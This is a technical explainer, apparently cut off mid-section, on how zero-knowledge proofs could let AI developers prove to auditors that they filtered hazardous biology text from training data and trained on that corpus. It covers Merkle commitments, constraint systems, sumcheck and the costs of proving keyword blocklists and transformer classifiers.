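# Zero-knowledge proofs of data filtering and training for frontier AI models

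## What a proof of data filtering has to show

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The idea dates from the 1980s, and its best-known uses today are in blockchains. A smaller literature applies it to machine learning. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 representative studies from June 2017 to August 2025. One possible application is proving that a developer filtered the text used to train a large language model. A developer may remove hazardous documents, such as laboratory instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, so that the model does not learn from them. Outsiders may want evidence of this, but the developer may not want to show them the text, which can be commercially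 valuable, licensed from others or full of personal data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would be the prover, an auditor who does not trust the developer would be the verifier, and the text would stay private.

Most of a model's training text is used in pretraining, when a program adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, until the model predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The American company Reflection AI released the weights of its Beam model on 16 October 2026, as Marshall reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026). Anyone can download the 501.3 billion parameters, but the download does not include the 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Reflection describes its safety filtering of that text in a single paragraph of its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company removed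 duplicate passages to make memorisation less likely, removed or redacted personal data, and filtered out "not safe for work" content. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filtering. Reflection says elsewhere in the report that it filtered "harmful content", but it does not specifically claim to have removed text about biological or chemical weapons. The paragraph on filtering gives no thresholds or counts, and readers cannot check it.

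Reflection did check its data internally. Before training began, it compiled the text into a frozen file of sequences in exact training order, with a record of the source document behind every span of tokens. A separate job then validated the sources, the mixture and the token counts. Only Reflection saw the result, so an auditor gains nothing from it directly. But the frozen file is close to what a cryptographic proof needs, which is a dataset that exists in full before the first training step and does not change afterwards. However, Reflection's system allows engineers to replace the part of the file not yet used in training. A developer who did this during a run would have to account for the replacement as well.

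### Three statements in one claim

A document classifier takes a document and returns a score, and a filter keeps the documents whose scores fall on one side of a threshold. Reflection used classifiers to judge the quality of web pages. It applied thresholds to the scores of English and scientific pages and compound rules to pages of code, which cut its web text (not counting other languages) from 19.5 to 9.7 trillion tokens. A hazard filter can work in the same way, with a score that estimates danger instead of quality.

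Training on the retained text proceeds in gradient steps. At each step the program takes a batch of text, measures the model's prediction error on it, and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error grows with each weight. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

Here θₜ is the weights at step t, gₜ is the gradient and ηₜ is the step size. In practice most developers replace gₜ with running averages of past gradients, which makes the formula more complicated without changing the principle. Reflection's first 3,547 steps used 178.5 billion tokens, or about 50 million per step. If the batch size stayed constant, pretraining took about 473,000 steps.

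A developer's claim to have filtered its training data then divides into three statements:

- The filter statement: every document in the retained corpus (the documents left after filtering) passes the filter.
- The corpus statement: every training step used only text from the retained corpus.
- The chain statement: the released weights are the end of that sequence of steps, starting from known initial weights.

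Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A developer could filter one corpus faithfully and train on another, or train one model on the filtered corpus and release a different one.

The filter statement covers only the documents a developer retains. If a developer starts with ten documents and keeps seven, it has to prove that those seven pass the filter, but it doesn't have to prove anything about the other three. The statement is still true if the developer discarded a harmless document. If it secretly kept a hazardous one, that document is either in the retained corpus, where its proof would fail, or outside it, where the corpus statement rules out training on it. A strict filter therefore greatly reduces the amount of proving. Deduplication and filtering cut Reflection's English-language web text from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion, and only the remaining text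 would need proofs. A hazard filter that discards a small share of its input reduces the work less, but its developer still doesn't have to account for the whole raw crawl. Repetition in the training data reduces the work further, because one proof per document covers every repetition. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were distinct.

A proof that a filter ran does not show that the filter catches what it should. If a classifier gives a passing score to a recipe for a nerve agent, the recipe stays in the corpus and the proof is still valid.

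The corpus statement is hard to specify because a classifier judges documents, while a model trains on sequences made from pieces of them. Reflection made Beam's pretraining sequences, each 16,384 tokens long, by cutting up documents, shuffling the pieces and joining them. A proof would have to cover the cutting and joining, or else apply the filter to the finished sequences. "Every training step" also includes the stages after pretraining, so a statement about the pretraining corpus alone would be incomplete. Reflection trained Beam on a further 950 billion tokens in a stage called midtraining. In the larger part of that stage, 90 percent of the data was new, and much of it was text that other models had rewritten or generated from licensed sources. Reflection then trained Beam with reinforcement learning on more than 100 million of the model's own attempts at tasks.

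The chain statement has to cover the initial weights as well as the final ones. If the developer could choose the initial weights freely, it could start from a model already trained on hazardous text, run a few training steps on clean data, and prove only those steps. Pretraining normally starts from random weights, so the developer could derive them from a public random seed that the auditor can check.

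Peng and colleagues separate verifiable inference, which is proof that a given model produced a given output, from verifiable training. When the filter is a neural network, the filter statement falls under inference, because the classifier is already trained and the developer proves its output on each document. The corpus and chain statements fall under training. Each training step includes the equivalent of an inference pass, then computes the gradient and updates the weights, so it takes more work to prove than inference on a model of the same size.

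### Commitments and Merkle trees

An auditor needs assurance that the developer cannot substitute one corpus for another between the filter statement and the corpus statement. A commitment, which is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, provides this assurance. Commitments are usually built from a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, so a developer that publishes a document's hash cannot later replace the document with a different one that matches. However, an auditor could test whether the corpus contains a particular web page by hashing the page and looking for a match, so the developer adds a secret random string to the document before hashing it.

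Publishing one hash per document would be unwieldy for billions of documents, so developers can use a Merkle tree. With four documents, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D), then hashes the two pair values together. The final value, called the root, commits the developer to all four documents. To show that C is among them, the developer supplies C, the hash of D and the pair value of A and B. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. The proof grows by only one hash each time the corpus doubles. Reflection had 97 billion web pages after removing exact duplicates. A tree over that many documents has 37 levels, so a membership proof would take 37 hashes, or about 1.2 kilobytes. The developer can also keep C private by proving in zero knowledge that it knows a document and a path of hashes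 leading to the root.

The closest formal version of the corpus and chain statements comes from work on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) takes as public inputs a hash of the initial weights, a description of the training procedure and a Merkle root of the dataset. The prover shows that there are batches, all from the committed dataset, for which the update equation holds at every step. Each step's proof contains hashes of the weights before and after that step. The hash after one step must equal the hash before the next, so the proofs form a chain from the initial weights to the released ones. A manifest alongside the dataset records eligibility rules, but the formal statement covers each document's membership in the dataset and not its score, so it does not include the filter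 statement. A developer could add the filter statement by proving it about the same Merkle root.

### Soundness, zero knowledge and succinctness

Soundness protects the auditor. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Lavin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it to mean that no efficient prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. The guarantee is limited to efficient provers because it rests on assumptions about which mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Spot checks give a much weaker guarantee. If one document in a million is hazardous, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has a 99.9 percent chance of finding none.

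Zero knowledge protects the developer because the auditor learns nothing about the private data, known as the witness, beyond the truth of the statement. For example, a proof that a document scored below 20 does not reveal whether it scored 3 or 19. Anything in the statement, such as the threshold or the number of documents, becomes public.

A succinct proof is much smaller than the data behind a computation, and checking it is much faster than repeating the computation. Without one, a developer could still prove its work by handing over all the data and letting the auditor rerun everything. For Beam's pretraining, the auditor would need 23.8 trillion tokens of text and 6,144 GPUs for nearly four weeks. *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)*, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, warns that people often confuse succinctness with zero knowledge and write "ZK"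 when they mean "succinct". A SNARK is a succinct proof that the prover can produce once, without a dialogue, for anyone to check later. A SNARK that is also zero-knowledge is usually called a zk-SNARK. A developer that used a SNARK without zero knowledge could leak parts of its corpus through the proof.

### From a program to an accepted proof

A small example shows how a program becomes a proof. Suppose a filter counts how often a document mentions each of two suspicious terms. It multiplies the first count, x, by a weight u and the second count, y, by a weight v, and keeps the document if the sum is at most 19. The developer keeps the weights secret so that nobody can tailor text to get past the filter. As a program, the filter is one line: keep = (u·x + v·y <= 19). Let u = 3 and v = 5, and let both counts be at most 10, so the sum cannot exceed 80.

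Most proof systems work in a finite field, here the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13 and 10 · 10 gives 3. Division is exact, so nothing is ever rounded. Dividing by 2, for example, means multiplying by 49, because 2 · 49 = 98, which reduces to 1. But a field has no natural order. The numbers −8 and 89 are the same element, so "at most 19" has no direct meaning.

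The developer therefore has to express the program as constraints, which are algebraic equations that all hold if and only if the program ran correctly and kept the document. In the common form that Lavin and colleagues describe, each constraint sets the product of two quantities equal to a third. Each of the two multiplications gives one constraint. For the comparison, the developer subtracts the score from 19 and shows that the result fits into five binary digits, b₀ to b₄, and so lies between 0 and 31. A score above 19 gives a negative number, which in this field becomes a number between 36 and 96 and does not fit into five digits. The table shows the constraints for two documents. The first has counts 2 and 1 and scores 11. The second has counts 4 and 3 and scores 27, but a dishonest developer tries to pass it off as harmless by entering 4 instead of 12 for the first product.

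| Constraint | Document scoring 11 | Document scoring 27, with a forged value |
|---|---|---|
| u · x = p | 3 · 2 = 6, holds | 3 · 4 = 4, fails |
| v · y = q | 5 · 1 = 5, holds | 5 · 3 = 15, holds |
| bᵢ · (bᵢ − 1) = 0, for each of five digits | b₃ is 1, the rest 0, holds | all digits 0, holds |
| (b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄) · 1 = 19 − p − q | 8 = 8, holds | 0 = 0, holds |

There are eight constraints in all, and the forgery violates only one. An auditor who checked one at random would probably miss it. The developer also cannot simply send all the values over, because they include the secret weights and counts. Polynomials solve both problems. The developer numbers the constraints from 1 to 8 and constructs a polynomial A(X) whose value at each number is the left factor of that constraint, a polynomial B(X) for the right factors and a polynomial C(X) for the results. If every constraint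 holds, A(X) · B(X) − C(X) is zero at 1, 2, and so on up to 8. It is then a multiple of Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − 8), so there is a polynomial h(X) with

A(X) · B(X) − C(X) = h(X) · Z(X)

If even one constraint fails, no such h(X) exists.

The developer commits to these polynomials, the auditor picks a random number r, and the developer reveals the value of each polynomial at r with a short proof that it matches the commitment. The auditor checks the equation at that one point. Both sides have degree at most 14, and two different polynomials of degree at most 14 agree at no more than 14 points, so a cheating developer gets through with probability at most 14 in 97. That is far too high, but only because the field is so small. With a prime near 2²⁵⁶, the probability is below 1 in 10⁷⁵. Even a single false value, which was easy to miss among the constraints, then makes the equation fail at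 almost every point.

A complete system needs a few more parts. A further check ties A, B and C to a single list of values, so that p cannot be 6 in one constraint and 7 in another. Random terms mask the revealed values, which makes the proof zero-knowledge. To avoid a live exchange, the developer can compute r by hashing its own commitments (the Fiat–Shamir heuristic). Some proof systems also require public parameters generated from a secret, and Lavin and colleagues point out that anyone who learns the secret may be able to forge proofs. The developer should therefore not generate these parameters alone. A real filter proof would also have to show that the counts x and y come from a document in the committed corpus, which requires extra constraints for the counting and for the hashes of the Merkle tree.

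### What makes proving expensive

None of the properties above limits how much compute the developer needs to produce the proof. This is usually measured by proving overhead, the work needed to prove a computation divided by the work needed to run it. In *Twist and Shout* (2025), Setty and Thaler wrote that the overhead was still in the hundreds of thousands for zkVMs, systems that prove the execution of ordinary programs. Specialised systems can have much lower overhead, but even a far smaller ratio is prohibitive when the computation is large. At an overhead of 1,000, a proof of Beam's pretraining would occupy the original machines for about 75 years, though the same ratio may be acceptable for a filter that takes little compute to run.

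Part of the overhead comes from exact field arithmetic. GPUs train models with short floating-point numbers, which they round constantly with almost no extra computation. A prover has to multiply real numbers by a scale factor and store them as integers. With a scale of 100, 1.25 becomes 125 and 0.30 becomes 30. Their product is 3,750, which the prover must divide by 100 and round to 38. It must then prove that it rounded correctly and that no number grew large enough to wrap around the prime. The result still differs slightly from the floating-point one, so Akgül and colleagues accept each updated weight if it lies within a set tolerance of the correct value. Common hash functions also add overhead because they manipulate individual bits, so Akgül and colleagues use one designed for field arithmetic.

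Intermediate values also add to the prover's work. A normal program can discard p and q once it has added them, but the prover in the example had to commit to both, and to five binary digits that the program never computed. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) finds that most of a prover's work is committing to data and proving that the committed data is well-formed. A large model involves a lot of data. The optimiser that Reflection used keeps two running averages for every weight, so the state of the training run after each step is about 1.5 trillion numbers, not counting the values computed within the step. Much of the research on faster provers aims to reduce what the prover must commit to, notably through the sumcheck protocol, which replaces a claim about a large sum with a claim about one random point.

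Nonlinear functions add to the computation a proof requires because a field has only addition, multiplication and their inverses. In the toy filter, the comparison took six constraints and the two multiplications took two, although a processor performs a comparison in a single instruction. Neural networks contain many nonlinear functions. The softmax function, which a transformer uses to turn scores into proportions, requires exponentials and a division, and common optimisers require square roots. Akgül and colleagues approximate softmax within a fixed error and use lookup arguments, which prove that a value appears in a precomputed table, instead of writing the function out as equations.

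## A hazard filter and the cost of proving it

The cost of a filter proof depends on what the filter computes, and few developers publish enough detail to estimate it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes one hazard filter closely enough to write it as a formula. The filter targets "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning dual-use biology that is not itself dangerous but stands in for knowledge that is. The researchers trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then annealed it on 50 billion tokens. Annealing is a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text, and it corresponds to Beam's midtraining.

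### The Deep Ignorance filter

The filter has two stages. The first checks every document against a keyword blocklist and sends any document with two or more listed terms to the second, a neural classifier. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology, then review each term for its relevance to biological risk. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers were in the dual-use papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, many of them innocuous, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells". The first stage sent 8.42 percent of the 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the 89 million annealing documents to the classifier.

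The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, an encoder of about 395 million parameters that reads a passage and returns a score instead of generating text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents. It can read at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This threshold is very low, equivalent to about a 1 percent likelihood of being hazardous. Even so, the two-stage filter removed only 4.96 percent of annealing documents, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had escalated.

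O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering added 0.83 percent to the compute for training one model. They put training at 8.32 floating-point operations per parameter per token, which gives

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²²

The usual multiplier is 6, and the paper's is higher mainly because its training run recomputed intermediate values to save memory. The filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations. About 70 percent of these went into building the classifier, mostly to generate and label examples with Llama. Running the classifier on the escalated documents took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.25 percent of training. A proof of the filter statement has to cover only this run, because an auditor can test a fixed classifier without knowing how the developer trained it.

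Compared with training, the filter took a larger share of machine time than of operations. Filtering used 80 H100 GPUs for about 1.5 days, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. If the classifier had performed operations as fast as the training runs did, it would have needed fewer than 40 GPU-hours. The blocklist probably accounts for part of the difference, because it runs on ordinary processors and is not included in the operation count.

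### The filter as a statement about each document

For a document d, let c(d) be the number of blocklist terms it contains, and let s(d₁), …, s(dₖ) be the classifier's scores on its chunks. The filter keeps d if

c(d) ≤ 1, or max s(dᵢ) ≤ 0.0105

The developer has to prove this for every document in the retained corpus. The "or" saves a lot of work because each document needs a proof of only one condition. A document with at most one term needs a proof about strings. An escalated document that the filter kept needs a proof of the classifier's scores, since the number of terms doesn't matter once the scores are low enough.

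In the annealing data, 90.64 percent of documents would need the string proof. About 4.4 percent, or 3.9 million documents, would need a proof of neural inference, and the 4.96 percent that the filter removed would need no proof. But O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with other escalated documents that the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text steady. If they did this one for one, the share needing a neural proof would return to about 9.4 percent.

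These percentages understate how much computation the neural classifier does, because that depends on the number of tokens, and escalated documents tend to be long. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, the classifier's computation on the pretraining data corresponds to about 88 billion tokens, or roughly 18 percent of the text, although only 8.42 percent of the documents were escalated. This estimate is rough because any padding of short chunks would inflate it.

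A stricter threshold means the proof takes less computation, because fewer escalated documents stay in the corpus. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents. Another 7.48 percent had been escalated by the blocklist but stayed in the corpus, and each of those documents would need a neural proof.

Writing the filter as a formula also means settling details that a description in words can leave open. O'Brien and colleagues give the escalation rule both as "two or more" terms and as "more than two". The developer would have to choose one for the proof, and also decide whether a repeated term counts twice and where the chunks begin and end. But the developer can leave out the classifier's last step, which converts raw scores to a probability. A probability of at most 0.0105 means that the raw score for "hazardous" is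 at least 4.55 below the raw score for "harmless", so a subtraction and a comparison are enough. Fixed-point rounding may push a few documents to the wrong side of the threshold, but the developer can drop them.

### Proving that a term is absent

Proving that a document contains a term is fairly easy. The developer commits to the position where the term starts and proves that the characters there match. Proving that a term is absent is harder because it could start anywhere, so the proof has to account for every character.

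*Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) proves that a committed document does or does not match a regular expression, a formula for a text pattern, and skips any part of the document that cannot affect the answer. Proving that a DNA sequence of 32 million characters lacked a certain variant took 14 seconds, because the pattern specified where to look. A proof about a redacted email of 1,000 characters took almost 7 seconds, because the pattern covered most of the text. A blocklist term can occur at any position, so Reef cannot skip any of the text when checking for one.

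Searching for 6,178 terms separately would also take 6,178 passes over each document. An Aho–Corasick automaton finds them all in one pass. It is a table of states and transitions, in which each state stands for the longest ending of the text so far that is also the beginning of a listed term. If the list contains only "virus" and "rust", the letters "viru" lead to the state "viru", and an "s" then leads to "virus", which is a hit. If a "t" follows, no listed term continues "virus" with that letter, but "rus" is the beginning of "rust", so the automaton falls back to the state "rus" and reads the "t" from there, for a second hit. It never rereads earlier text, and it makes at most two transitions per character on average.

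To prove such a run, the developer commits to the sequence of states and shows that every step (state, character, next state) appears in the table. For the Deep Ignorance rule, the table could also list how many terms end at each state. The proof would add up these numbers over the run and show that the total is at most one.

The closest precedent comes from virus scanning. In *Efficient Zero Knowledge for Regular Language*, Raymond, Evers and colleagues proved that all 2,479 program files in a Linux distribution contained none of the 110,692 strings they had derived from a virus scanner's signatures. The automaton that searches for these strings has 19 million states. They published the set of transitions that never complete a forbidden string, so a file is clean if all the transitions it uses are in this set.

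The prover can establish the subset claim by showing that one polynomial divides another, as with the constraints in the toy filter. The set {a, b} corresponds to the polynomial (X − a)(X − b), and one set lies inside another exactly when its polynomial divides the other's. However, the automaton takes the same transition many times as it reads a file, and a repeated factor would make the division fail. The prover therefore also has to show that it removed the duplicates correctly. The circuit has 124 constraints per byte of input: 30 for the automaton, 34 for encrypting and hashing the file, and 60 for handling the duplicates.

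Proving all 747 megabytes took 54 hours on four servers with 112 virtual processors each and cost $1,350. The combined proof is 1.96 megabytes, and an auditor can check it in 6.5 seconds. At the same cost per megabyte, string proofs for the roughly two terabytes of Deep Ignorance pretraining text would cost about $3.6 million, while the compute contract for all of the project's pretraining runs was $476,000. So proving the blocklist may be a large part of the total proving cost, even though running it costs almost nothing.

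Proving should take less computation per byte for a hazard blocklist. An automaton for 6,178 terms probably has about 100,000 states, which would reduce the part of the work that depends on the automaton's size. That part took about 30 of the 38 seconds for one 64-kilobyte file. Raymond and colleagues also suggest replacing the subset proof with a lookup argument, which would make the prover's work independent of the automaton's size and might remove the need to deal with duplicates. The prover would still have to process every byte of text. Some other designs scale much worse. According to Angel and colleagues, the number of constraints in Zombie and ZK-Regex grows with the document's length multiplied by the number of states, whereas in Raymond and colleagues' system it grows with their sum. With 100,000 states, multiplication would make even a short web page require a great deal of computation.

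A developer could also run the string search inside a zkVM, which avoids having to design a circuit. *Prezta* (Wei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) did this for access-control rules, using the RISC Zero zkVM on a machine with 16 virtual processors. With a standard pattern-matching library, proving a search for a single short string, such as a name or an IP address, took between 54 and 509 seconds. Most of that time was spent proving the construction of the automaton. Building the automaton in advance and proving only the search cut the time to between 7 and 15 seconds, about the same as Reef on the same patterns.

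Much of the remaining proving time is fixed overhead for each proof. Proving an empty program took 3.8 seconds, and RISC Zero rounds the length of every computation up to a power of two. At 3.8 seconds each, separate proofs for the 375 million pretraining documents with at most one term would take 45 years on that machine, even without searching any text. A developer would therefore have to put many documents into each proof.

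Web pages complicate the proof because a filter should search their text and ignore the markup. *Coral*, by Angel, Celi and colleagues, shows how to prove that a committed file parses correctly under a given grammar. The prover can then prove facts about selected parts of the file. A developer can avoid this step by committing to text it has already extracted, but then the auditor can't tell whether the extraction was correct.

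In both Reef and the virus-scanning system, the auditor knows the patterns. This may be a problem for a hazard filter, because a list of terms that mark dangerous text can itself be sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms in their paper, and the creators of the dataset they worked from did not share their own blocklist. If the list stays secret, the developer has to commit to the automaton, and someone has to confirm that the committed list contains real hazard terms, because a list of 6,178 nonsense words would let everything through and still produce valid proofs. Wei and colleagues rely on a trusted authority for this, which signs a commitment to the compiled access rules. The device that checks a proof stores only that commitment.

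### Better filters and harder proofs

The simplest way to avoid neural proofs is to remove every document the blocklist escalates. O'Brien and colleagues also tested this version, which removes 9.36 percent of annealing documents, nearly twice as many as the two-stage filter. Much of the additional loss is harmless text. On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share is probably far lower on ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are rarer. With its threshold at 0.5, the classifier flagged only about one in nine of the escalated pretraining documents.

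The 98 percent figure mainly describes scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The labelled web pages in the test set all came from documents that the blocklist had already escalated, so the test could hardly reveal hazardous pages that the blocklist misses.

The table shows how the choice of filter affected the trained models. The hazard questions come from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of biothreat proxy knowledge on which guessing would give 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues asked them with and without the answer options visible. The last column averages four general benchmarks. All values are percentages of correct answers.

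| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hazard, options shown | Hazard, options hidden | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist only | Two-stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

All three filters reduced hazardous knowledge by about the same amount. The model with only a blocklist scored about two points lower on general benchmarks than the models with a two-stage filter. Most of that gap comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model did just as badly on it, so the gap may be largely noise. On these results, a developer that wants a proof that takes less compute loses little by dropping the classifier. The loss could matter more to a developer that wants its model to be good at biology, because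 the blocklist alone removes harmless biology documents.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many as earlier post-training safeguards did. This makes filtering attractive for models with public weights. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it.

A linear classifier, which adds up term weights as the toy filter does, would fall between the blocklist and the encoder in both accuracy and the amount of proof work. The automaton has to find the terms anyway, so the proof only needs to add one addition per hit and one comparison per document. But a linear classifier ignores context, and a news report about an outbreak can share many terms with a laboratory protocol, so it would probably rescue some, but not all, of the harmless documents that ModernBERT rescues.

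A large language model could account for context better than a small encoder, but it would take far more compute to run. Llama 3.3 70B has about 177 times as many parameters as ModernBERT-Large. Running it on all the escalated pretraining documents would take roughly 40 percent as much compute as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model, before any proving overhead. O'Brien and colleagues instead used Llama to label about 75,000 escalated documents and trained ModernBERT partly on those labels. This suits a proof well because the developer does not have to prove how the classifier was built, so the proof covers only the small model. However, ModernBERT may not reproduce all of Llama's decisions.

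Filters can also classify individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a page with one dangerous passage loses only that passage. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve. They first trained models of 521 million parameters, with filter thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 percent of tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

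The advantage grew with scale. Rathi and Radford measured how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need less than 1/7,000 of the compute used to train the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 of the compute used to train the document-filtered one. The token-filtered model answered consumer health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect. Medicine is a much broader subject than biological weapons, and these models were much smaller than Beam, so the ratios may not carry over.

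Token filtering is the hardest of these filters to prove. The classifier has to score every token, so every document needs a neural proof, not just the 8 or 9 percent that a blocklist escalates. A developer could run the token classifier only on documents that a blocklist escalates, but it would then miss any passage that the blocklist misses. The proof would also need a comparison for each token, although one pass of the classifier can score every token in a chunk.

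Rathi and Radford tried two ways of applying the filter, one of which makes it harder to prove. In the first, they replaced each filtered token with a placeholder. A developer can do this before training and commit to the edited text as its retained corpus, and the training rule only has to ignore errors in predicting placeholders. In the second, called loss masking, the model still reads the filtered tokens as context, but the training program ignores its errors in predicting them. The hazardous text stays in the training data and the filter's decisions take effect only inside each gradient step, so a developer could not prove the filter separately from the training run.

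## Proving a transformer's forward pass

The developer has to prove the scores that the classifier ModernBERT-Large gives to every escalated document the developer keeps. ModernBERT-Large is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens (attention), then processes each token's vector separately (the feed-forward step). One run from input to output is a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which needs further constraints.

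Most research on proving forward passes is meant to assure customers who pay for a large model that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper one. A classifier performs nearly the same operations, so the same methods work for it. The prover converts the model's numbers to integers and commits to the weights. It then proves the matrix products with the sumcheck protocol and the remaining functions with lookup arguments, and shows that each layer's output is the next layer's input. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses similar components to certify an auditor's chosen evaluation of a committed model.

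### Integers and commitments

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved a forward pass of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in less than 25 seconds. They first quantised the model, which means that they replaced every weight and intermediate value with a 16-bit integer q. The integer stands for the real number S(q − z), where S is a scale and z is the integer that represents zero. After each multiplication, the prover restores the scale with a ratio of two fixed integers and rounds (leaving out z for simplicity):

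q_out = round((C₁ / C₂) · q_x · q_y)

Quantisation reduced GPT-2's accuracy only slightly. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 29.3 to 29.5 on the WikiText-2 dataset and by less than 0.5 on two other datasets.

The prover then commits to a polynomial whose values are the weights. It reuses this commitment in every later proof, but it needs new commitments to the intermediate values computed for each input.

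### A matrix product through sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a matrix A, with one row per token, by a weight matrix B. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The prover has committed to A and B and wants to convince the auditor that C is correct, again in the field of integers modulo 97.

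Instead of recomputing every entry, the auditor checks one random combination of them. It picks a random number r for the rows and s for the columns, say r = 2 and s = 3. It multiplies the first row by 1 − r and the second by r, does the same for the columns with s, and adds everything up:

C(2, 3) = (−1)(−2)·19 + (−1)(3)·22 + (2)(−2)·43 + (2)(3)·50 = 100

Modulo 97, this is 3. The function C(r, s) is the multilinear extension of the matrix C. It returns the original entries when r and s are 0 or 1, so C(0, 1) is 22, and it is also defined at every other point. If any entry of C is wrong, the function's value changes at nearly every point.

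The prover can combine the rows of A with the same r, which gives −1·(1, 2) + 2·(3, 4) = (5, 6). Combining the columns of B with s gives −2·(5, 7) + 3·(6, 8) = (8, 10). If C really is the product of A and B, then

C(2, 3) = 5·8 + 6·10 = 100

Sumcheck reduces this sum to a claim about a single point. The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line 5 + X is 5 at X = 0 and 6 at X = 1, and the line 8 + 2X is 8 and 10 at the same places. The prover sends the product of the two lines:

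g(X) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X²

The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, which matches C(2, 3). It then picks another random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144, or 47 modulo 97. At X = 4 the two lines have the values 9 and 16, whose product is also 144. These values are A(2, 4) and B(4, 3), single points on the extensions of the committed matrices. The prover can therefore reveal them with proofs that they match the commitments, and the auditor can check the multiplication.

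Suppose the prover had changed the 50 in C to 51. Then C(2, 3) would be 106, and the prover would need a polynomial with g(0) + g(1) = 106, such as 43 + 18X + 2X². This passes the first check, but at X = 4 it gives 147, which is 50 modulo 97, while the committed matrices still give 47. In a field of realistic size, such a forgery almost never succeeds, for the same reason as in the toy filter.

With longer rows, the prover repeats the step, and each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, but the prover's work grows with n², the number of entries in each matrix. For large matrices, proving the product can therefore take fewer operations than computing it, although each operation is slower because it acts on large field elements.

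Qu and colleagues sped up the step that combines rows and columns. The matrix entries are small integers, so the prover can precompute multiples of each random weight and then only has to add them. The prover also skips the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two. These changes cut the time for all of GPT-2's matrix products from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds on a single thread.

### Softmax, GELU and normalisation

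The other functions in a transformer are harder to prove. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, and softmax turns a token's scores x₁, x₂, … into proportions by dividing each e^xᵢ by the sum of these exponentials. GELU, a common function in the feed-forward step, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which requires computing a square root.

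A finite field has no exponential function, and its exact division doesn't help here because the prover needs the ordinary quotient, rounded to an integer at some scale.

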